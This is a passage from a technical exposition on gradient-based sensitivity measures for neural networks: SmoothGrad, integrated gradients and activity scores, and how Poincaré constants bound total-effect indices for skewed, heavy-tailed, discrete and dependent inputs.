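In the earlier term x_3 + 0.1·sin(50·x_3), the ripple raised ν_3 to 13.5, although T_3 is 1.005. Smoothing with noise of s = 0.1 multiplies the ripple by about 0.000004. This brings the mean squared SmoothGrad to 1.00 and removes almost all of the overestimate.

But the same smoothing would also hide a ripple large enough to matter. If the ripple's amplitude is 1 instead of 0.1, T_3 is 1.5, but the mean squared SmoothGrad is still 1.00. An input that enters the model only through sin(50x) would score almost zero, and an analyst who screened by SmoothGrad would discard it. For normal inputs, σ_i²·E[SG_i²] is an upper bound on the total effect of input i in f_s, but not in f.

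The noise level determines how much of f remains after averaging. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values as the usual level. At 10 per cent, a wave that completes one cycle over a pixel's range keeps 82 per cent of its amplitude, and a wave that completes five cycles keeps 0.7 per cent. At 20 per cent, the one-cycle wave keeps 45 per cent.

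These figures are for a wave in one input. For a wave that runs through many inputs, k² in the damping factor becomes the sum of the wave's squared frequencies in those inputs. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and a wave has a frequency of 0.5 in each of 784 pixels, so that moving one pixel over its whole range covers less than a tenth of a cycle. Noise with s = 0.15 reduces the wave to 11 per cent of its original amplitude. A wave with the same frequency in only one pixel would keep 99.7 per cent. SmoothGrad can therefore suppress a response that varies slowly with each pixel but is spread over the whole image.

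The noise also moves inputs outside their permitted range, where training has not constrained the network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a separate source of noise in the maps and estimates its share at about 12.6 per cent in a simple experiment.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove for a class of layered networks that the distance between the smoothed and the raw gradient is at most proportional to s and to the square root of the number of inputs. They also find that smoothed maps change less when the network is retrained on different data. They recommend strong smoothing for learning about the phenomenon behind the data and weak smoothing for debugging a particular network. The recommendation for debugging applies to estimating T_i for a trained network, because T_i is a property of that network.

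The effect of smoothing varies a lot between architectures. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures the graininess of saliency maps by their average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad reduced this from 0.390 to 0.286 for a convolutional ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 when ReLU was replaced with a smooth activation function, and from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer. This frequency runs from pixel to pixel across the image, whereas k in the damping factor concerns changes in a pixel's value, so these figures don't measure how much of the output's variance smoothing removes.

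VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradient instead of its mean:

VG_i(x) = Var[g_i(x + ε)].

VarGrad measures curvature and interaction. For small s, it is about s² times the sum of the squared second derivatives that involve x_i. It is zero wherever the gradient is constant, so a model that is linear in all its inputs has a VarGrad of zero for every input, however steep the slopes. VarGrad therefore gives no upper bound on T_i on its own. It also does not estimate the smoothed model's gradient, as SmoothGrad does, although Sarpong and Commey describe both methods that way.

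Together, the two methods recover something useful. The mean square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

E[SG_i(X)²] + E[VG_i(X)] = E[g_i(X + ε)²].

The right-hand side is the mean squared gradient over an input distribution that the noise has widened. For normal inputs, the widened variance is σ_i² + s², and multiplying the right-hand side by this variance gives a valid upper bound on T_i for the original model with the wider inputs. Squaring each noisy gradient before averaging gives the right-hand side directly. In the ripple example, it is still 13.5 because squaring first prevents the positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

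### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients compares the prediction at x with the prediction at a reference point x′, the baseline, which is often an input of all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the distance that the input moves:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Setting the baseline x′ to zero and replacing the integral with the gradient at x gives gradient × input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the two methods give the same scores for almost every input when the baseline is zero, because the gradient is constant along each ray from the origin.

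The signed average of IG_i is a poor measure of importance because positive and negative scores cancel. The variance of IG_i over the input distribution is more informative. If f is additive (no inputs interact), IG_i(x) is the main effect at x_i minus the main effect at x′_i. The baseline term is constant, so the variance of IG_i is exactly T_i. This holds however strongly f curves or oscillates along x_i, so for additive models integrated gradients estimates T_i better than the mean squared gradient does.

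Interactions break the agreement. For f = x_1·x_2 and a baseline of zero,

IG_1 = x_1 · ∫₀¹ t·x_2 dt = x_1·x_2/2,

and IG_2 is the same. Each has a variance of 1/4, although T_1 and T_2 are both 1. Completeness forces the two inputs to share the product, whereas a total-effect index counts it in full for both. The understatement grows with the order of the interaction: for a product of m inputs, the variance of each score is 1/m², while every T_i is still 1. Since the mean squared gradient is also 1 for each input of such a product, it is exact where integrated gradients is at its worst.

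This can reverse a ranking. In x_1·x_2 + 0.6·x_3, x_3 has a T_i of 0.36, about a third of the value for x_1 or x_2, so it ranks last. The variances of integrated gradients are 0.25 for x_1, 0.25 for x_2 and 0.36 for x_3, which ranks x_3 first.

Nor is the variance a lower bound on T_i. If the baseline for x_1·x_2 is (0, 3) instead of the origin, each score has a variance of 2.5. The model and the input distribution have not changed, and neither have the total-effect indices. (The covariance of IG_i with f(X) is better behaved in one respect: these covariances always add up to V. They split x_1·x_2 into two halves, so they too differ from total-effect indices whenever inputs interact.)

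Expected gradients replaces the fixed baseline with random draws X′ from the input distribution and averages the scores:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − X′_i)·g_i(X′ + t(x − X′))],

where t is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging this over x as well gives exactly zero for every input and every model. Exchanging the two endpoints reverses the sign of the distance and leaves the distribution of points along the line unchanged, so the contributions cancel in pairs. A global measure therefore has to use squares, absolute values or variances.

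The variance of EG_i equals T_i for additive models, as with a fixed baseline, and is again 1/4 for x_1·x_2. Random baselines remove the dependence on an arbitrary reference point, but the variance is still not a bound on T_i. The straight line between two typical inputs can cross a region where inputs are rare, and steep slopes there can make the variance larger than T_i.

### The methods on two functions

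Two small functions show how much these averages can differ. In the first, f = x_1 + x_2², the terms have variances of 1 and 2, so the total-effect indices are 1/3 and 2/3. In the second, f = x_1·x_2, V is 1 and each input has an index of 1. The table gives T_i before division by V, and s is the noise scale for SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

| Quantity | x_1 in x_1 + x_2² | x_2 in x_1 + x_2² | Either input in x_1·x_2 |
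|---|---|---|---|
| T_i | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean squared gradient × input | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Mean squared SmoothGrad | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean VarGrad | 0 | 4s² | s² |
| Variance of integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Variance of expected gradients | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |

In the first function, the slope along x_2 is 2x_2, which averages to zero, so the mean gradient is zero for the more important input. The mean squared gradient ranks the two inputs correctly but exaggerates the difference between them, as the Hermite expansion predicts for a term of degree 2. Gradient × input exaggerates it further, because the slope is already largest far from zero and is then multiplied by the distance from zero. SmoothGrad leaves the gradients of both functions unchanged, because they are linear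 in x and symmetric noise averages out.

Only integrated and expected gradients give the right values for the first function. For the second, they are the only methods that give too little relative to its scale of T_i = 1 even though they lose nothing through signs or missing squares. Curvature along an input makes the mean squared gradient too large, and interactions make integrated and expected gradients too small. A network can have both curvature and interactions, so neither kind of average is always better. But the mean squared gradient is safer for screening because the direction of its error is known when the inputs are independent and f is smooth enough.

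### The average gradient outer product

All the averages above treat one input at a time. The average gradient outer product also records how the slopes along different inputs vary together. It is the d × d matrix

G = E[∇f(X)·∇f(X)ᵀ],

where ∇f is the vector of partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is E[g_i·g_j], so its diagonal contains the mean squared gradients.

The eigenvectors w_1, w_2, … of G are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalue λ_j is the mean squared slope of f along w_j. If λ_j is zero, f does not change in that direction. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and call the span of the first n eigenvectors the active subspace. To get back from directions to individual inputs, they define the activity score

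α_i(n) = Σ λ_j·w_ij², for j = 1, …, n,

where w_ij is the i-th component of w_j. With n = d, the sum is ν_i. With fewer eigenvectors it leaves out non-negative terms, so α_i(n) ≤ ν_i. The omitted part is at most λ_{n+1}, because the squared components w_ij² for one input add up to 1. It follows that

T_i ≤ C_i·ν_i ≤ C_i·(α_i(n) + λ_{n+1}).

Constantine and Diaz state the outer inequality for inputs uniform on [−1, 1], but they give the constant as 1/(4π²) when it should be 4/π². With the printed constant, the inequality fails even for f = x_1, which has variance 1/3 and activity score 1.

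Without the eigenvalue λ_{n+1} in the bound, a small activity score does not justify discarding an input. For x_1 + x_2² with normal inputs, G is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and the leading eigenvector points along x_2. The activity scores for n = 1 are therefore 0 and 4, although x_1 accounts for a third of the variance. Adding λ_2 = 1 gives a correct bound, which for x_1 happens to be exact. Constantine and Diaz give the example (x_1² + x_2²)/2, where the two eigenvalues are equal and the choice of leading eigenvector is arbitrary. One valid choice gives the second input a score of zero, although the function is symmetric in the two inputs.

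Constantine and Diaz recommend placing the cut at a large gap between eigenvalues, but even then the order of the inputs can change. In their model of a piston with seven inputs, the largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue. The spring coefficient has a total-effect index of 0.067 and the piston weight has one of 0.051. Their mean squared gradients, 0.0040 and 0.0032, give the same order, but their activity scores, 0.0007 and 0.0018, reverse it, although Constantine and Diaz describe the rankings as consistent. Most of the spring coefficient's influence lies in directions the score leaves out. The matrix is useful for finding combinations of inputs that drive the output, but its diagonal is enough to bound T_i, and adding λ_{n+1} can only loosen the bound.

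Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, use the off-diagonal entries as well. A Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides a total among players by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. Duan and Ökten take the worth of a set of inputs to be the sum of its mean squared gradients plus |E[g_i·g_j]| for every pair in the set. Each pair's term then splits equally between its two members:

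φ_i = ν_i + ½·Σ |E[g_i·g_j]|, for all j ≠ i.

This needs no sum over subsets of inputs, and every term comes from the same sample of gradients. φ_i is at least ν_i, so C_i·φ_i is also an upper bound on T_i, but a looser one.

The extra term measures whether the two slopes tend to have the same sign or opposite signs. Duan and Ökten interpret it as the contribution of second-order interactions, but it is 1 for x_1 + x_2, which has no interaction, because both slopes are always 1. For x_1·x_2, a pure interaction, the slopes are x_2 and x_1, and their product averages to zero. In Duan and Ökten's Ebola model, three inputs get much larger values than would be expected from their activity scores. The slopes along these inputs never change sign, so nothing cancels in their cross terms, but Duan and Ökten attribute the larger values to interactions.

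The term can also make a correct ranking wrong. In x_1 + x_2 + 1.2·x_3·x_4, the total-effect variances are 1 for x_1 and x_2 and 1.44 for x_3 and x_4, and the mean squared gradients equal them. The derivative-based Shapley values are 1.5 for x_1 and x_2 and 1.44 for x_3 and x_4, which puts the less important pair first.

### Logit, probability or loss

Every quantity in this section depends on which output f stands for. A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training uses a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Ye and Farnia differentiate the logit, while Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour differentiate the logarithm of the probability. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability itself.

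An input can dominate a logit yet have no effect on the probabilities or the loss. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits x_1 + 3·x_2 and 3·x_2. For the first logit, the total-effect indices of x_1 and x_2 are 0.1 and 0.9. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is x_1. For either probability, and for the loss with a given label, the total-effect index, gradient and attribution scores of x_2 are therefore all zero. Ranking inputs by their effect on the first logit would put x_2 first, even though it cannot affect any decision.

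Even without such a shared term, the conversion changes the weight of each data point. With two classes, let z be the difference between their logits and p the probability of the first class. The chain rule gives

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p)·∂z/∂x_i.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and about 0.01 where p is 0.99. Once squared, this factor makes the same slope of z count more than 600 times as much at the boundary as where p is 0.99. The mean squared gradient of the probability therefore mostly reflects inputs near the boundary, while the mean squared gradient of z counts the same slope equally at every input.

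For the loss, the factor is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, apart from the sign. It is 0.01 when a prediction is right with 99 per cent confidence and 0.99 when it is wrong with the same confidence. Once the factor is squared, the same slope of z counts nearly 10,000 times as much in the second case, so a few confident mistakes can determine the average. The loss also takes the label as an input, and in real data labels are not independent of the other inputs.

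The gradient upper bound holds for any of these outputs under the same conditions as before, provided that ν_i, T_i and V all refer to the same one. Gradients of the logit cannot bound a total-effect index for the probability unless the analyst accounts for the conversion. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the mean squared gradient of the probability is at most 1/16 of that of z. This gives

T_i ≤ C_i·E[(∂z/∂x_i)²]/16

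for the probability, which is usually loose because the factor is far below 1/4 for most confident predictions.

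## Skewed, heavy-tailed and truncated input distributions

The gradient upper bound, T_i ≤ C_i·ν_i, holds for any independent input whose Poincaré constant C_i is finite, and the inputs of one model can have quite different distributions. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss list the distributions engineers use most often, many of which are skewed or truncated: triangular, exponential, Weibull, Gumbel, and truncated normal and lognormal. The main task in applying the bound to these inputs is finding C_i, and some distributions have no finite C_i.

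### Inputs on different scales

The constant also puts inputs with different units on a common scale. Suppose a model computes a risk score from a patient's haemoglobin h, in grams per decilitre, and platelet count p, in billions per litre:

f = 0.4·h + 0.02·p.

Let h and p be independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 60. Their mean squared gradients ν_i are 0.16 and 0.0004, so by this measure haemoglobin is 400 times as important as platelets. Multiplying by the Poincaré constants C_i, which are 2.25 and 3,600, gives 0.36 and 1.44. These products equal T_i because the model is linear, so platelets matter four times as much as haemoglobin. Reporting haemoglobin in grams per litre would divide its ν_i by 100 and multiply its C_i by 100, leaving the product unchanged.

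The same thing happens without a change of units when one input varies less than another. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2013) uses a standard test function whose 20 inputs have a mix of distributions. One input, uniform on [0, 1], has a mean squared gradient of 2,044 and a total-effect index of 0.173. Another, normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a larger mean squared gradient, 2,857, but an index of only 0.029. Multiplying the mean squared gradients by C_i and dividing by V gives 0.209 and 0.029, which ranks the two inputs correctly.

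### Formulas for the constant

Lamboni and colleagues also brought a general formula into sensitivity analysis. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of X_i and ρ its density. Then the bound holds with

C = 4·(sup min(F(x), 1 − F(x)) / ρ(x))²,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all values x of the input. The fraction is large at a point where the density is low but a good deal of probability lies on both sides. A function that climbs near such a point takes clearly different values on the two sides, and so has a large variance, while few draws land on the slope.

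The formula becomes simpler for log-concave distributions, meaning those whose log-density is a concave function. They have a single peak, and their tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. The supremum is then reached at the median m, and the constant is

C = 1/ρ(m)².

For an exponential input with rate λ, the density at the median is λ/2, so the formula gives 4/λ², which is the exact Poincaré constant. For a normal input it gives 2πσ_i², more than six times the exact value of σ_i². Lamboni and colleagues left the factor of 2π out of their table and so accidentally printed the right constant for the untruncated normal distribution. But for a truncated normal input in a flood model, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss report that restoring the factor raises the bound on the input's index from 0.198 to 1.244, which is no longer informative.

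They also improve the general formula by replacing min(F, 1 − F) with F·(1 − F), which is never larger and is half as large at the median. Because the formula squares this term, the change can cut the constant by a factor of four. The proof starts from the logistic distribution, whose exact constant is 4, and maps it onto the distribution of interest. If the map never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the constant is multiplied by at most L². The rule for rescaling units is a special case.

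Another of their results is useful when a density is known only approximately, as it usually is. Multiplying a density by a factor that varies between a and b, then normalising it, multiplies the Poincaré constant by at most b/a. For example, any density on [0, 1] that stays between 0.5 and 2 has a constant of at most 4/π², or about 0.41.

### Checking that the constant is finite

The general formula can return infinity even when a finite constant exists, so it can't settle whether the bound is available. Muckenhoupt's criterion can. For values above the median, compute

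A₊ = sup P(X_i > x)·∫_m^x dt/ρ(t),

and define A₋ in the same way for values below it, using P(X_i < x) and the integral from x to m. The Poincaré constant is finite exactly when both are finite. If A is the larger of the two, then A/2 ≤ C_i ≤ 4A.

For the exponential distribution, P(X_i > x) is exp(−λx) and the integral grows like exp(λx)/λ², so their product approaches 1/λ². The criterion therefore places C_i between 0.5/λ² and 4/λ², and the true value is 4/λ². A range whose ends differ by a factor of eight is generally too wide for ranking, but the criterion is easy to compute and detects cases where using the unweighted bound would be a mistake.

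### The exact constant

The exact constant comes from asking which function has the largest variance for a given mean squared slope. On a bounded interval [a, b], with the density written as exp(−V(x)), that function h solves

h″ − V′·h′ = −λ·h, with h′(a) = h′(b) = 0,

for the smallest positive λ that allows a solution. (V is here the negative log-density, not the output variance.) The Poincaré constant is 1/λ. For a uniform input on [0, 1], V′ is zero, the solution is cos(πx), and λ is π², which recovers the familiar constant.

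Few other densities have such a simple solution, so Roustant, Barthe and Iooss solve the equation numerically. They divide the interval into small cells and consider only functions that are linear within each cell. This gives an eigenvalue problem with two matrices, one containing the average products of the basis functions and the other the average products of their slopes. The smallest positive eigenvalue approximates λ, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the cell width. The calculation depends only on the input's distribution, so it needs no runs of the model.

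For an unbounded input, one applies the method to longer and longer intervals. The constant never decreases as the interval grows, so the answers approach the true value from below, sometimes slowly. An exponential input with rate 1, cut off at h, has the constant

C_i = 1/(1/4 + π²/h²).

Truncating the distribution at h = 10 removes less than 0.005 per cent of the probability but lowers the constant from 4 to 2.87. An analyst who uses 2.87 for the full exponential distribution has no guaranteed bound.

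If the limit is real, on the other hand, truncation makes the bound much better. Cutting the same distribution off at 3 removes 5 per cent of the probability and lowers the constant to 0.74. (It also changes the input distribution, and with it T_i and V, so a truncated input isn't a free substitute for an untruncated one.)

The table compares the exact Poincaré constants with the variance, which is a lower bound for them, and with the two formulas. ρ(m) is the density at the median.

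| Distribution | Variance | Exact C_i | C_i / variance | 4·(sup F(1 − F)/ρ)² | 1/ρ(m)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.083 | 0.101 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 6.28 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Double exponential, density exp(−\|x\|)/2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.167 | 0.173 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Standard normal truncated to [−1, 1] | 0.291 | 0.333 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 2.93 |

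The ratio of C_i to the variance is the factor by which the gradient upper bound overstates T_i when f is linear in x_i. It is small for the bounded distributions in the table and for the normal, but it is 4 for the exponential. That is enough to reverse a ranking. Take

f = X_1 + 1.5·X_2,

with X_1 exponential with rate 1 and X_2 standard normal. Both inputs have a variance of 1, T_1 is 1 and T_2 is 2.25. The bounds are 4 and 2.25, so the less important input comes first. Dividing inputs by their standard deviations removes their units but doesn't make their gradients comparable as bounds, because the shape of the distribution matters too.

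The exponential constant is this large because the bound must hold even for functions that grow very fast in the tail. Heredia and colleagues show that the functions exp(ηx) come arbitrarily close to the constant as η approaches λ/2, where their variance becomes infinite. No function attains it. A constant of 4 is therefore pessimistic for a model whose output grows no faster than linearly.

### Gaps in the distribution

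A bounded input can also lack a finite constant. Suppose that X_i is uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Let f be 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, with a smooth rise in between. Every draw of X_i falls where f is flat, so ν_i is zero. But T_i is 1/4, so no finite multiple of ν_i is an upper bound on T_i.

This error is worse than the looseness in earlier examples because an analyst who screens by ν_i would discard the only input that affects the output. It could plausibly occur in a classifier. If an input's values form two clusters that correspond to the classes, a network that separates the classes well can be flat on both clusters and steep only between them.

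When a little probability does fall in the gap, the constant is finite but large. Suppose that 1 per cent of the probability is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the rest is divided equally between the outer intervals. A function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the gap and is flat elsewhere has a variance of 0.248 and a mean squared slope of 0.01, so C_i must be at least 24.8, about 23 times the variance of the input. The bound is valid but almost useless for gentler functions. A sample of 100 random draws also has a 37 per cent chance of missing the gap, in which case the estimated ν_i for this function would be zero.

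### Mapping every input to a uniform scale

Converting every input to a uniform one to avoid these constants changes the slopes. If X_i has a continuous distribution, U_i = F_i(X_i) is uniform on [0, 1], and the model becomes a function of U_1, …, U_d. T_i and V stay the same because each u_i corresponds to exactly one x_i. But by the chain rule, the derivative with respect to u_i is g_i/ρ_i(x_i), which becomes very large in the tails, where the density is small.

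Roustant, Barthe and Iooss show how badly this can go with f = x_1 + x_2 and two standard normal inputs. In the original variables, each ν_i is 1 and V is 2, so the gradient upper bound is 1/2, exactly the total-effect index. After the conversion, the mean squared gradient is

∫ φ(x)·(1/φ(x))² dx = ∫ √(2π)·exp(x²/2) dx = ∞,

where φ is the standard normal density. The simplest possible model has acquired an infinite bound.

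Any sample still gives a finite estimate, so the failure is easy to miss. The squared slope is 6.3 at x = 0 and about 50,900 at x = 3, so a few extreme draws determine the average, which keeps growing as larger samples include more extreme values. The conversion also makes even a linear model strongly nonlinear and so harder to approximate, which is why *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* advises against it.

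Heredia's general rule is that a smooth, invertible change of variable carries a Poincaré inequality from one distribution to another with the same constant if the squared gradient is weighted by the square of the map's slope. For a map from a normal input to a uniform one, this weight is φ(x)², which cancels the 1/φ(x)² in the squared gradient. The bound became infinite only because the calculation omitted the weight.

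These objections do not apply to networks that take rank-transformed inputs from the start, because f is then already a function of the uniform inputs and the constant 1/π² applies to its gradients.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tails fall more slowly than any exponential, and such distributions have no finite Poincaré constant. One example is the Pareto distribution, a common model for incomes and file sizes. In its simplest form, X_i is at least 1 and P(X_i > x) = x^(−α) for some α > 0. The integral of 1/ρ in Muckenhoupt's criterion grows like x^(α+2), so its product with P(X_i > x) grows like x². This holds for every α, so the constant is infinite even when α is large and the tail is thinner.

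A simple function shows how variance can far exceed mean squared slope. Let α = 3, and let f be zero up to a point t, rise with slope 1 from t to 2t, and stay flat after that. Its mean squared slope is the probability of a draw between t and 2t, which is 0.875/t³. Its variance is about 0.25/t, because draws beyond t are rare but f takes values as large as t there. The ratio of variance to mean squared slope is about 29 when t = 10 and about 2,900 when t = 100. Truncating the distribution makes the constant finite, but the constant grows roughly as the square of the cut-off, so the bound would depend mainly on the analyst's choice of cut-off.

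A weighted Poincaré inequality restores the bound by counting slopes more heavily where the input is large:

T_i ≤ C·E[w(X_i)·g_i²].

For Pareto inputs, Heredia and colleagues prove that the weight w(x) = x² works for every α, with the exact constant 4/α². For the function above, the weighted bound is about 2.7 times the variance for any large t.

This weight comes from the change of variable y = log x. If x is a Pareto input, y is exponential with rate α, and the ordinary constant for that distribution is 4/α². The slope of f with respect to y is x·g_i, so the ordinary inequality in y is the weighted inequality in x.

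The same step deals with lognormal inputs, which are also heavy-tailed. If log X_i is normal with standard deviation s, then

T_i ≤ s²·E[X_i²·g_i²].

The average on the right is the mean square of gradient × input. It gives no upper bound for normal inputs, but it is the natural measure for a lognormal input, since such an input never reaches zero and its typical variation is proportional to its size.

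A lower bound can hold even where the ordinary upper bound fails. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss derive one for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. They use the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument with φ = −ρ′/ρ, which gives T_i ≥ 2·(E[g_i])² for the standard Cauchy distribution. For f = arctan(x_i), the lower bound is 0.5 and the true value of T_i is 0.82.

### Choosing a weight

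Weights can also tighten a bound that is already finite, as they did for uniform inputs. Heredia and colleagues build theirs from an increasing function q with mean zero and finite variance. Under mild conditions on q, the weight is

w(x) = −(1/(q′(x)·ρ(x)))·∫ q(y)·ρ(y) dy,

where the integral runs from the lower end of the input's range up to x. The weighted inequality then holds with constant 1, and the bound on T_i is exact whenever f is a multiple of q along x_i, plus a constant, where both the multiple and the constant may depend on the other inputs.

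Choosing a straight line for q gives the weight x/λ for exponential inputs, and so

T_i ≤ E[X_i·g_i²]/λ.

In the earlier example, X_1 + 1.5·X_2, weighting lowers the bound for X_1 from 4 to its true value of 1 and corrects the ranking. For some other functions, the weighted bound is looser. With λ = 1 and f = ReLU(x_i − t), the weighted bound is (t + 1)·exp(−t) and the unweighted one is 4·exp(−t), so weighting helps only if t is below 3. The unweighted bound is tighter for an effect confined to the top 5 per cent of the distribution.

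A straight line is a sensible default, but an estimate of the input's main effect can do better. Heredia and colleagues tested this on a product of five factors,

f = Π (1 + (x_i⁴ − 1/5)/(1 + a_i)),

with uniform inputs and a = (1, 2, 4.5, 90, 90). The total-effect index of the first input is 0.64. The unweighted bound on it is 2.07, which is useless, and the weight for straight lines gives 0.99, which is hardly better. The weight built from the true main effect gives exactly 0.64, and they came close to this with a main effect estimated from 150 model runs.

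The inequality holds for any suitable increasing q, so a poor estimate of q loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. The main restriction is that q must be monotonic. If an input has a U-shaped effect, as one did in the flood-cost model, no increasing function resembles it and the bound stays loose.

The weight also cannot be too small near the ends of a range. For a uniform input on [−1, 1], the weight (1 − x²)² gives a valid inequality with constant 1, but Heredia and colleagues prove that no exponent above 2 does. With a larger exponent, functions that rise steeply enough near the ends would have a large variance and almost no weighted slope.

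### Discrete inputs

Many inputs take only discrete values, such as a yes-or-no answer or a number of hospital visits. A network still has a derivative with respect to such an input, but the derivative describes how the output changes as the input moves towards values it never takes. For an input that is either 0 or 1, the function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 to 1 but has zero slope at both values, so its mean squared gradient is 0 even though the input affects the output. The opposite error occurs with x² − x, which is zero at both values but has slopes of −1 and 1, giving a mean squared gradient of 1 for an input that has no effect.

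With two values, the remedy is to replace the derivative with the actual difference. If X_i is 1 with probability p and Z stands for the other inputs, then

T_i = p(1 − p)·E[(f(1, Z) − f(0, Z))²].

This is an equality, so there is no constant to find. Computer scientists use the same quantity, up to a factor of 4, for functions whose output is also 0 or 1. *Randomized query composition and product distributions* (2024) defines the influence of an input as 4p(1 − p) times the probability that flipping it changes the output, which is 4·T_i. In that field, the Poincaré inequality is that the influences sum to at least 4V. Dividing by 4V gives the fact that total-effect indices sum to at least 1.

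For counts, the difference between neighbouring values takes the place of the slope. If X_i has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, then

T_i ≤ λ·E[(f(X_i + 1, Z) − f(X_i, Z))²],

with equality when f is linear in the count. *High-Dimensional Ultra-Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) derives weights for more general count distributions from birth–death chains, which are random processes that move up or down by one step at a time. If μ(n) is the probability of the count n, the squared difference between n and n + 1 gets the weight

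(n + 1)·μ(n + 1)/μ(n).

For a Poisson distribution this is λ at every n, which gives the inequality above. The constant for other distributions depends on how quickly the chain converges to its stationary distribution.

As with continuous inputs, more than one weight is possible. *Cutoff on abelian groups* (2026) points out that many birth–death chains converge to the same Poisson distribution and that each yields a different weighted inequality. It bounds the constants with a discrete analogue of Muckenhoupt's criterion, including the same factor of 4. Using differences takes more computation than using derivatives, because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs, whereas each discrete input needs an extra evaluation of the network at every sampled point.

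## Dependent inputs

All the bounds so far assume independent inputs, but the inputs to trained networks are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, the word "San" makes "Francisco" more likely to follow, and in a table of patients, weight tends to rise with height. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that 86 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and 98 directions account for the same share in CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 pixel values each.

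Analysts sometimes use gradient measures on data with dependent inputs. For example, Duan and Ökten computed their derivative-based Shapley values for stock-price and housing data whose inputs they describe as dependent, but the bounds they quote hold only for independent inputs.

### The variance decomposition

When inputs are dependent, the ANOVA terms are correlated, so V includes their covariances as well as their variances. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) prove that a decomposition still exists under certain conditions on the joint distribution. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) splits each input's index into the variance of its own term and that term's covariance with the others.

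These two parts can be enormous and almost cancel. Take two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.99, and let

f = x_1 − x_2.

The inputs are nearly equal, so V is only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. The term x_1 has variance 1, or 50 times V. Its covariance with the term −x_2 is −0.99, or −49.5 times V. The index is the sum of these two multiples, 50 − 49.5 = 0.5.

### Two ways to redraw an input

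When inputs depend on each other, the redraw formula for T_i has two versions. The new value of X_i can come from either its conditional distribution given the other inputs, X_−i, or its marginal distribution.

Write T_i^c for half the mean squared change in f under a conditional redraw. It equals

T_i^c = E[Var(f(X) | X_−i)],

the variance that remains when all the other inputs are known. Write T_i^m for the same quantity under a marginal redraw. Both equal T_i when the inputs are independent, and dividing by V gives a conditional and a marginal total-effect index.

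Hahn and colleagues point out that only the marginal version is zero exactly when f ignores input i. The conditional version can be zero for an input that the network relies on. Suppose a table records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Redrawing one column conditional on the other always returns the value already there, so T_i^c is zero for both.

A marginal redraw would instead pair 35 °C with 40 °F, a combination that never occurs. Hahn and colleagues estimate T_i^m by copying a single input value from one data point into another, such as a pixel from one image into a different image. The result can depend entirely on how the network behaves on such hybrids. Suppose that, for the two correlated inputs above, f is zero while x_1 and x_2 differ by less than 1 and rises with slope 1 as the difference grows beyond that. The inputs practically never differ by that much, so the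 output is effectively constant. But after a marginal redraw they differ by more than 1 almost half the time, and T_1^m is 0.28.

Conditional redraws avoid unrealistic inputs only if the analyst knows the conditional distribution. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this distribution is hard to model for real-world data, and that a poor model of it still produces mostly unrealistic inputs.

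The table compares the two versions for the sum and the difference of the correlated inputs. The main-effect index here is the share of V that X_i predicts by itself. The values in the table are the same for both inputs.

| Quantity | x_1 + x_2 | x_1 − x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance V | 3.98 | 0.02 |
| Main-effect index | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Conditional total-effect index | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Marginal total-effect index | 0.251 | 50 |
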